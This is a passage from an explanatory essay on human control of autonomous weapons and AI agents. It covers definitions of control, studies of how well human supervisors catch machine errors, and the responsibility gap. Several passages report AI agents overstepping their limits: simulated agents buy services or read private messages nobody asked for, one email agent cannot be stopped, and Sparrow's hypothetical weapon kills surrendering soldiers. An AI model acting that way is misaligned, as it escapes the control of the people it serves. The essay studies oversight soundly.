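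This is convincing if we distinguish control of a device, a process and an outcome. A person controls a device if it starts, stops or changes when she tells it to. She controls a process if she determines how it runs, including the rules it follows. She controls an outcome if she determines what happens in the end. The shooter controls the device, since the gun fires only when he pulls the trigger. He also controls much of the process, because he could point the barrel somewhere else. But he does not control the outcome, because he does not determine whom the bullets hit.

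The comparison with an autonomous weapon is inexact, because wind acts on a bullet after the gun has fired, whereas the munition selects its target as part of its operation. If the commander does not know how it will select between a tank and a bulldozer, she is uncertain about the process as well as the outcome. Wood could answer that the commander controls the process through the limits she sets before release. That is a good answer if the limits determine which target the munition selects, but not if the munition relies on something like the husky classifier, which followed a rule its users would never have chosen.

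Even the blind shooter may pass Wood's test, which requires him to foresee the outcomes and know how to narrow them. He knows that the bullets will land somewhere nearby and that he could fire into a bank of earth instead. The people nearby therefore have to rely on other rules for protection. Wood says, for example, that using an unpredictable weapon may breach the legal duty to limit its effects, even though its users control it.

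### Orders and outcomes

By the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably occur with her order and not without it. Suppose she orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time. If the weapon is reliable and nobody else would attack the compound, she controls whether it is bombed.

Himmelreich then changes the order so that the weapon must patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets. While out of contact with the commander, it finds one and bombs it. She did not control whether it bombed this target, because in similar situations the same order might have led it to bomb another target or none. But she did control the broader outcome that the weapon went out and bombed some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and argues that controlling it means controlling a risk.

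He compares the commander to a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer controls whether a captive dies, but not which one. This is a good example of control over a broad outcome, because the killer can be certain that someone will die. The commander's broad outcome is much less specific, since it includes bombing nothing, bombing a tank and bombing a school bus. Even if the weapon chose targets at random, she would control that outcome by deciding whether to launch.

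Himmelreich's account is more useful when the outcome is narrower. If the commander can rely on the weapon to attack only armoured vehicles in one valley before 6 a.m., she controls whether it attacks something of that kind, and the limits Wood describes are a way of achieving this. This commander has much more control than one whose weapon may attack anything in a province, although neither can intervene after launch.

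Himmelreich models his definition on regulative control, so it requires the power to make things go otherwise. The commander uses that power when she gives or withholds the order, and she does not need it while the weapon is in the air. This makes his definition stricter than Fischer's in one respect. Suppose a second officer would have ordered the same bombing if the commander had not. On Himmelreich's definition, the commander did not control whether the compound was bombed, because it would have been bombed anyway. He avoids such cases by assuming that officers' areas of command do not overlap. Fischer would disregard the second officer, just as he disregards the instructor who does nothing.

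His definition is less strict about the machine because it does not require the weapon to respond to moral reasons. If a school bus drives into the area and the weapon bombs it, the weapon has failed to track a reason against the attack, but the commander may still have controlled the risk of this happening.

| Who | What people must control | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | The process, at each attack | Someone who understands the situation starts each attack |
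| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The process, including the people in it | Its behaviour varies with human reasons, and someone understands it and her responsibility for it |
| Wood | The device and the process it carries out | Its users can foresee roughly what it will do and know how to narrow the possibilities |
| Himmelreich | An outcome, described narrowly or broadly | The outcome reliably depends on someone's order |

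### Gaining control by giving it up

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a task can increase a person's control. This is possible if someone can give up control over a process and gain control over its outcome. A person who heats a room with a wood stove can intervene at any moment by adding a log or closing the vent, but the room is often too hot or too cold. If she installs a thermostat, she no longer decides when the heating comes on, but she gets the temperature she wants. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make a similar point about cars that respond to a driver's general aims.

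The control gained by delegating to a device depends on the device working well and on the person's aims staying the same. If a visitor feels cold, someone with a stove can add a log, but someone whose thermostat is locked until morning cannot raise the temperature. Delegation also adds less control when people cannot easily tell whether the task is going well. The owner of a thermostat can feel that the room is cold, but a commander may learn only after the attack that her munition hit a bulldozer instead of the intended target.

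### What remains in dispute

Some of these disagreements are verbal, and much of the disagreement disappears once people say whether they mean control of the device, the process or the outcome. Wood says that the blind shooter controls his gun and uses it negligently, while Article 36 would say that nobody has adequate control over the shooting. Both would forbid it, and they agree about what the shooter can and cannot do. In the patrol case, Himmelreich can grant that the commander did not control which target the weapon bombed, and his critics can grant that she decided to take the risk. Whether this is enough to hold her responsible is a separate question.

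The disagreement about timing affects what engineers should build, so it is more than a dispute over definitions. Wood relies on limits set in advance, while O'Connell wants a human decision very near impact. They could agree on every definition in the table and still disagree about whether to launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

Definitions also don't settle whether people should be able to overrule a system that is right. Suppose the engineers offer the townspeople a lever that opens the gates by hand, but people in similar towns have pulled such levers in a panic and caused more floods than they prevented. Someone who values only the fit between what the gates do and what people have reason to want should refuse the lever, because it would make that fit worse, but someone who thinks people should have the final say over the machines they live with may want it anyway and accept some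 extra flooding.

The example assumes that everyone knows the gates never fail, but nobody could know that about a real system. A classifier can pass every test and still be responding to snow. So even someone who cares only about fit has a reason to want the lever, as insurance against undiscovered faults. The value of that insurance depends on how often the person holding the lever would notice a fault in time and how often she would pull the lever when nothing was wrong.

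## What human supervisors achieve in practice

Experiments, usage data and accident reports give some idea of how well people notice a machine's faults and step in. In several of them, supervisors missed most of the errors they were supposed to catch, but the results vary widely with the task and what the supervisor can see.

### Why watching a machine is hard

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains that as a machine does more, its operator's skills and awareness of the situation fade, so the operator is least prepared to intervene when it matters most. For example, a pilot who seldom flies by hand may have to do so in exactly the conditions that the autopilot could not handle.

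Several effects can weaken human supervision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, declines over time. An operator can also lose situational awareness, meaning she no longer knows what is happening around the system or what it implies. These problems need different remedies. A break may restore an operator's attention, but she still has to find out what the machine did while she was away.

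In a classic test of automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had none. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who had no aid. Students with the aid also followed its advice when it was wrong, although accurate instruments contradicted it. Both groups could see the same instruments, so the aid had changed how students used information they already had.

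### What users of AI agents approve

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. This does not prove that they fail to read the requests, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share were harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they are willing to object, although a plan gives them more to disagree about, including matters of taste.

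According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point either turned off the agent's permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. In those sessions, the user may still be at the keyboard but no longer approves each action.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, usually under a minute. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to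 stepping in when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is plausible, and in Baum and Laux's terms it would mean that users change from gates to switches. It is less reassuring, however, because users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). They were evidently following the work, but this does not show that they would have noticed a dangerous command. The data also come only from Anthropic's products, and Anthropic's own model classified the reasons.

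### Tests with planted errors

To measure how often people miss errors, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands planted early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those planted after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with declining vigilance.

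An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so a person and the check together would have stopped 943. Amoroso and Tamburrini's case for a human check relies on people and machines making different mistakes. Here the mistakes largely overlapped, and the testers did worse on the commands the machine missed than on those it caught.

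Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. The programmer Simon Willison still finds the main conclusion convincing. He writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "confirmation fatigue is real", but adds that the check would miss 11 per cent of harmful actions. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in material that the agent reads.

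People can miss an agent's errors even when they read its work before approving it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who were trying to check a coding agent's work. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions.

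Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 per cent. The others failed at different points:

- In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did some checking beyond the supplied checks.
- In 40, she examined a risk that was relevant to the task.
- In 35, she produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, she recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, she then fixed the defect. (Participants fixed the other two defects by less targeted means.)

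One task asked for a program that adds up a customer's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could run the supplied example or test a cancelled charge and see nothing wrong. To expose the defect, she had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The amount they typed or moved the cursor wasn't a good sign of who was checking well either. When participants found the defect, they spent longer on the task and more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An organisation would learn little about how many errors a supervisor catches by counting her clicks or asking whether she is sure.

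### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines timings from that report with one reported by Smart Cities Dive.

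| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, but it never correctly classified her or predicted her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognised that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |

The car approached at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres a second. The system detected the pedestrian when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but the operator looked up only when it was about 20 metres away.

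The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established route. In-car video shows the operator looking down towards where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

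They also found that Uber had done too little to prevent this. The company had turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and its replacement system left hard braking in an emergency to the operator. Fortune notes that Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. A second person might have watched the road or told the first to put the phone away. The operator could control the car directly, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a view of the road, but Uber had made her the last safeguard in a job where people predictably stop paying attention.

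Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Some writers would call her a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails.

### The Patriot crews

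During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. Three airmen died. The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, according to a British military summary reported by The Register (2004). It mistook the F-18 for an attacking ballistic missile.

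Unlike the operator in Tempe, the crews were not distracted. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command found that the crew that hit the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and had fired in what it believed was self-defence. The British defence ministry described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

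The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, found that the Patriot air-defence system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot units also received little information from other air-defence systems, so a crew could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. An operator who doubted the software would have had few ways to check it.

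Automatic operation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to deliberate. But in the 30 days of fighting, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so the software worked well for its main purpose. The Board recommended better identification equipment and more operator control over the system's major actions.

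Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts place these shootings in a longer history in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which examines 28 air-defence systems and several major accidents. They argue that as manufacturers automated more of the detecting, tracking and selecting of targets, operators went from actively controlling the machine to mainly supervising it. States could still say that a human was in control, although the human did less and less of the work that a decision to fire depends on.

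Bode and Watts argue that an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's output. The Patriot crews fell short on all of these. Bode and Watts also argue that decades of such practice have led states to accept a very limited human role as normal. Their evidence is strongest on how the role has changed. It is weaker on how often operators fail, because shooting down an airliner leads to an inquiry, while correctly holding fire may leave no public record.

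### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. Officials can adopt an algorithm they could not otherwise defend, because a human will supposedly correct its mistakes.

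Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudulent. If the software cut off benefits by itself, the office would have to answer for the software's error rate. But if a caseworker must approve each decision, the office can say that a person always decides, even if she approves nearly everything. Critics of the software may then end up arguing about how careful she is instead.

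Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. This would prevent an agency from adding an approval button and assuming that it will help.

Many experiments support Green's claim that people oversee machines poorly. The claim that oversight requirements lead agencies to adopt worse systems is harder to establish, because it depends on what the agencies would have done without the requirements. Some might have bought the same software and run it without a caseworker. The Tempe car does show how a person's presence can replace another safeguard, since Uber relied on the operator to do what automatic emergency braking might have done.

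### When supervisors catch errors

People who supervise poorly under bad conditions may do better when those conditions improve. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit her role. Fatigue and distraction can undermine that self-control.

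These conditions help explain why the remedies differ from case to case. The operator in Tempe could steer and could have seen the pedestrian, but she was not watching. The Patriot crews were watching but lacked the information to recognise a friendly aircraft. Summer Yue knew what her email agent was doing and wanted to stop it, but could not from her phone. A better stop button would have helped only Yue, and better information about the aircraft would have helped only the Patriot crews.

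*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial, in which 113 people who did not work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the task required.

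That is far better than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test, and the designs may explain the difference. Yan described each action in plain language, including any money, data or recipient involved. The excesses were also common, so participants had little time to get used to approving everything. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68 per cent of the excesses.

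Yan also tested ways of asking people less often. In one group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions itself and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven excesses. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the excesses, no better than those who answered all 18 requests. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40 per cent. They had mostly chosen rules that told the agent to ask, and then approved two thirds of the excesses it asked about.

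This evidence favours live approval over setting rules in advance, at least for ordinary users with broad rules. It comes from a single-author preprint about an imaginary day, with no real money at stake. Only the initial recruits were randomly assigned, and all later ones joined the group that set rules. Still, it shows that people who approve each action can stop a substantial share of unwanted actions without blocking much useful work.

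Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw how their code had performed. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51 per cent afterwards. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because no group did the later tasks without feedback. Advanced programmers fixed more of the defects than beginners (57 per cent against 17 per cent), but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

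A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came right after an obvious failure by the agent, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a reliable agent will be hard to supervise because people seldom see it fail.

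Better displays have had mixed results. In the husky experiment, seeing what the classifier relied on made people more suspicious of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking what agents had done. People using an existing display, which listed the agent's steps, missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

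*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends changes to both the interface and the reviewer's job. Developers could add pauses at important decisions, and employers could rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them practised in the work they supervise. These suggestions draw on research about attention and skill, but the position paper does not test them together on people overseeing agents.

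### How much gets through

A simple calculation shows what these detection rates could mean for a busy reviewer. The numbers of requests are invented for illustration. Suppose agents send her 10,000 requests, of which 0.5 per cent, or 50, would do serious harm. The number of harmful requests that pass is

total requests × share that are harmful × share of those that she misses.

If she catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, she misses 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.864, or about 43. The next table repeats the calculation with detection rates from the studies. Those studies used different tasks, so the table can be used to compare possible outcomes but not to rank the groups of people.

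| Detection rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 13.6%, paid testers overall | 6.8 | 43.2 |
| 39.4%, programmers with hidden defects | 19.7 | 30.3 |
| 59.6%, non-experts with plain-language requests | 29.8 | 20.2 |
| 89%, Anthropic's automated check | 44.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose that the reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful requests also refuses 3 per cent of all requests, the rate among Claude Code users. Out of 10,000 requests, she refuses 300, of which only about 7 are harmful. Of the 9,700 she approves, 43 are harmful, or about 0.45 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent of all requests. Her employer can cite the 300 refusals as proof that she is exercising judgement, but the requests she approves are hardly safer than a random selection.

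A second reviewer with the same detection rate would reduce the 43 to 37 if her misses were independent of the first reviewer's. She would help less if both found the same requests hard to judge, which is more likely, and not at all if both missed exactly the same ones.

### Poor supervision and the need for a supervisor

The 910 testers who approved a dangerous command were all in the loop, and the command needed their approval. The Patriot crews and the operator in Tempe could also have acted differently. These cases refute the claim that putting a person at the controls guarantees adequate control. Together with Wood's will-offloading systems, they also count against any rule that an organisation can satisfy merely by appointing someone.

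These failures do not show that a system can be under adequate control without an operator. Most of these studies measure how well people supervise, and do not compare supervised systems with unsupervised ones. In Tempe, the car failed as well as the operator, and without an operator it still would not have braked hard for a pedestrian it could not classify. The investigators found that an attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash, which is evidence that a good operator can make such a car safer. Better software might also have prevented it. Fortune reports that Uber told the investigators its later software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

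Anthropic's test is the strongest evidence against the need for a person to approve each action, because it compared people with a machine on the same commands and the machine did much better. Data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. Even with the automated check, the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

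Supporters of the direct requirement can fairly reply that they want an operator who understands the situation and has time to judge it, not a tired person approving her sixtieth request. But if people review well for only a few dozen decisions at a time, an organisation that meets this standard must hire many reviewers, let its agents do less, or give up some uses altogether. Concern for dignity or responsibility may justify these burdens even where a machine would catch more errors. Anyone defending the requirement on safety grounds, however, has to show that the operator reduces harm, and in some of these studies operators reduced it very little.

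The evidence about human attention also applies to relaxed accounts, which rely on people to set limits, test machines and read logs. Those people can trust a machine too much or overlook a rare fault. Participants who set rules in advance for Yan's simulated agent stopped fewer unwanted actions than those who had to approve each action.

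## Who is responsible when no operator took part

When a system causes harm without an operator, it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible, whereas a supervisor who approves a harmful command can at least be asked about it. Supporters of the direct requirement treat this as a reason to keep a person at the controls. Two papers from the 2000s described this problem precisely, one for machines that learn and the other for autonomous weapons.

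### Machines that keep learning

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for harm the machine causes while behaving as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. In both cases responsibility goes with control, because the manual allows the operator to predict what the machine will do.

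No manual can do this for a machine that goes on learning. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the rover's choice depended on what it had recorded since landing. The argument runs as follows:

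1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently because of them.
2. Some machines change their behaviour while they operate, in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of the harm that these machines cause.
4. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

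Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap. He describes programmers losing control in stages. A programmer who writes a program line by line can find and correct any mistake in it. A neural network stores information in numerical weights that she cannot read, so she can only test what the network does. A reinforcement learning system has to make errors to learn, often while people are already using it, and tests go out of date as it changes. If the machine also acts far from the programmer, she may not hear about a fault until long afterwards.

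One of Matthias's examples fits the conclusion badly. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made false alarms more common. Matthias says that the designers are not responsible for a false alarm if they made this limitation clear. But they foresaw the false alarms and decided to accept them, so it seems more accurate to say that they are responsible for that decision and have a good defence of it.

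He also dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, this guarantees nothing about a particular lift and so does not help to assign responsibility. Yet people are often held responsible for harms they could predict only as rates. A drug company that knows its product will injure one patient in 10,000 is responsible for selling it, even though it cannot say which patient will be injured.

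*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. But responsibility does not normally require complete control. A dog's owner, or the driver of a lorry on an icy road, can be held responsible without having it.

### Programmer, commander and machine

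Robert Sparrow turned the gap into an argument against a whole class of weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. There was no targeting error. The machine knew that the soldiers were surrendering and had a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow argues:

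1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, neither its programmer, nor the commander who sent it, nor the machine itself can justly be responsible.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The word "typically" allows for accidents, which happen in every war. Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect. He says the least we owe our enemies is that someone should take responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what her reasons were.

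The weapon's programmer is responsible if she was negligent, but she may not have been. She may have warned the buyers that it sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case those who used it anyway accepted the risk. And the more a weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect her program. Blaming her for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

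Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are only slightly unpredictable. Unlike a shell, though, an autonomous weapon can choose its target. If the commander's orders influence that choice without determining it, Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame her for it.

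That leaves the machine. To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. The machine would have to suffer in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent, so draining its battery would not count. He doubts machines ever will. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war would no longer avoid risking soldiers' lives.

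Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make too many decisions of their own for their commanders to control them fully, but they understand too little to be fully responsible for what they do. He expects machines to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that a system built to maximise some quantity cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. Sparrow agrees that the machine bears none, but he argues that the people do not meet the conditions for responsibility either. Ruling out the machine does not show that anyone else qualifies.

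His argument also covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests, because it is only about machines that act for reasons of their own. He says that existing autonomous weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The commander's loitering munition would probably fall into this group. He allows that having an operator approve each use of force by the more advanced machines would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the operator as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam the link.

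The second premise assumes that when any agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But someone who pays a killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer chose freely to commit it. If a free adult's choice does not clear the person who hired him, a machine's choice does not automatically clear the officer who launched it. We still have to ask what she knew and could have done.

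### Responsibility through command

Himmelreich argues that the commander can be responsible. He thinks the gap argument assumes that she has no control over whether the weapon does harm. He rejects that assumption because, on his analysis, her order gives her control over the risk. In Sparrow's case, the order determined whether an armed machine would fly over soldiers who might surrender. Himmelreich sees this as a step towards the more general conclusion that superiors can be responsible for what happens because they are in command.

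This answers the objection about control but not the one about knowledge. Suppose years of tests had revealed no sign that the machine might attack prisoners. The commander then controlled a risk she had no reason to know about, and blaming her for taking it would be harsh.

Military law already has a doctrine for superiors who did not commit a crime themselves. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes it as the basis for defining meaningful human control. Under the doctrine, a commander is criminally liable for violations by her forces if

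- the people who committed them were under her command,
- she knew about the situation, or should have known, and
- she failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent the violations, or to report and punish them.

The doctrine applies at every level, up to a country's civilian leaders. A commander must also look for reasonably available information, so she cannot defend herself by citing assurances she should have recognised as unreliable.

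Command responsibility is a useful model for control at a distance because it depends on the commander's control over the operation as a whole, not on her presence. Human Rights Watch thought the doctrine would usually fail for autonomous weapons, because a commander could neither prevent nor punish what the weapon did. Miller, a US Army lawyer, has a good answer about prevention. The commander can limit where and when the weapon operates, much as Wood suggests, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians away. If she does none of this, a court can ask why. If her superiors misled her about the weapon's reliability, they may be at fault instead.

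Applying command responsibility to machines requires extending the law. The doctrine makes a superior liable for her subordinates' crimes, but a machine commits no crimes because it has no criminal intent. The doctrine also requires the commander to have failed in some way, so it does not make her liable when everyone was careful.

Miller accepts that a commander who took every reasonable measure would not be liable for a completely unforeseeable act by a weapon. He thinks this excuse can apply only once, because after the first incident she has a duty to investigate, and if she keeps using the weapon without a remedy, she can no longer claim surprise. He compares the case to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unknown fault.

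This is convincing for a fault that recurs. But a weapon that keeps learning might fail in ten unrelated ways, each surprising a different careful commander. At some point the surprises themselves should count as a warning, though the doctrine sets no threshold. The duty to investigate also depends on investigators being able to find out why the weapon acted as it did. If they cannot, Miller expects that commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

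Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the problem can be solved within the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machines do. A defence minister might make such a promise before the first launch. This would give the victims' relatives someone to hold responsible, and it would not be unfair to the minister, who could have refused. But accepting responsibility would not mean that she knew about the attack or chose it. She might owe the families an apology and her resignation, but a court could hardly convict her of murder for making the promise.

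Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, reaches a similar conclusion by treating people and machines as unequal partners. He grants that an automated car or weapon may be a limited kind of agent, but says it acts under human supervision and authority. He compares this to an adult taking a child along to rob a bank, where the adult is more responsible even if the child carries out most of the robbery. To identify who is in the adult's position, Nyholm asks who sets the machine's goals, who can start or stop it, and who monitors and updates it.

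The responsible party need not be an operator. A company that monitors a fleet of driverless taxis and updates their software is supervising them, but a passenger is not. Nyholm's approach works less well for a munition that nobody can contact after launch, because the commander who gave it a goal no longer supervises it. She can be the senior partner over many missions if she studies each one and changes the next, but for a single flight Nyholm has to base her responsibility on what she decided beforehand, as Himmelreich does.

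### What the designer could have foreseen

Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, as we do with a drunk driver, depends on what the person could have foreseen when she made it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the philosopher Manuel Vargas, who observed that almost everyone in the free will debate relies on tracing. Vargas is also the best-known critic of tracing, and argued in his 2005 article "The Trouble with Tracing" that people often could not have foreseen what their earlier choices would lead to.

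One of Vargas's cases is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude to his employees as he lays them off. At 15, Jeff noticed that jerks did well with girls and set out to become one, and rudeness now comes naturally to him. We want to hold him responsible for how he treats his staff. If his rudeness is now so automatic that he no longer meets the conditions for responsibility, we have to trace his responsibility back to his decision at 15. But no teenager could reasonably foresee that trying to impress girls would lead him to humiliate employees decades later. Vargas concludes that we must either excuse people like Jeff, drop the requirement of foresight or find some other basis for holding them responsible.

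A designer of a learning system may be in a similar position. Matthias describes a robot pet that can change the way it walks. It tries out gaits in a family's flat, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The designer gave the robot the ability to learn but never imagined that it would gallop. If she could not have foreseen this, tracing responsibility back to her seems to leave nobody responsible.

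John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Vargas describes the outcome too specifically. Jeff could not have foreseen these layoffs, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. Similarly, the designer could have foreseen that a robot experimenting with its gait in people's homes might hit someone.

The reply needs a limit, because almost any harm is foreseeable if we describe it vaguely enough. A sensible limit would be that the description must be specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The robot may hit someone while trying a new gait" is specific enough, since it suggests a speed limit or a soft casing, and either would have protected the child even though nobody had thought of galloping. "The robot may cause harm" is too vague, because the only precaution it suggests is not using the robot at all.

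The designer also differs from Jeff because he made his decision once, at 15, whereas her company can keep watching how its robots behave, update their software and recall them. If she ignored parents' complaints about galloping last month, her responsibility may trace back to that and not to the original design. This reply does not help with the first accident, or with a product that its maker can no longer update.

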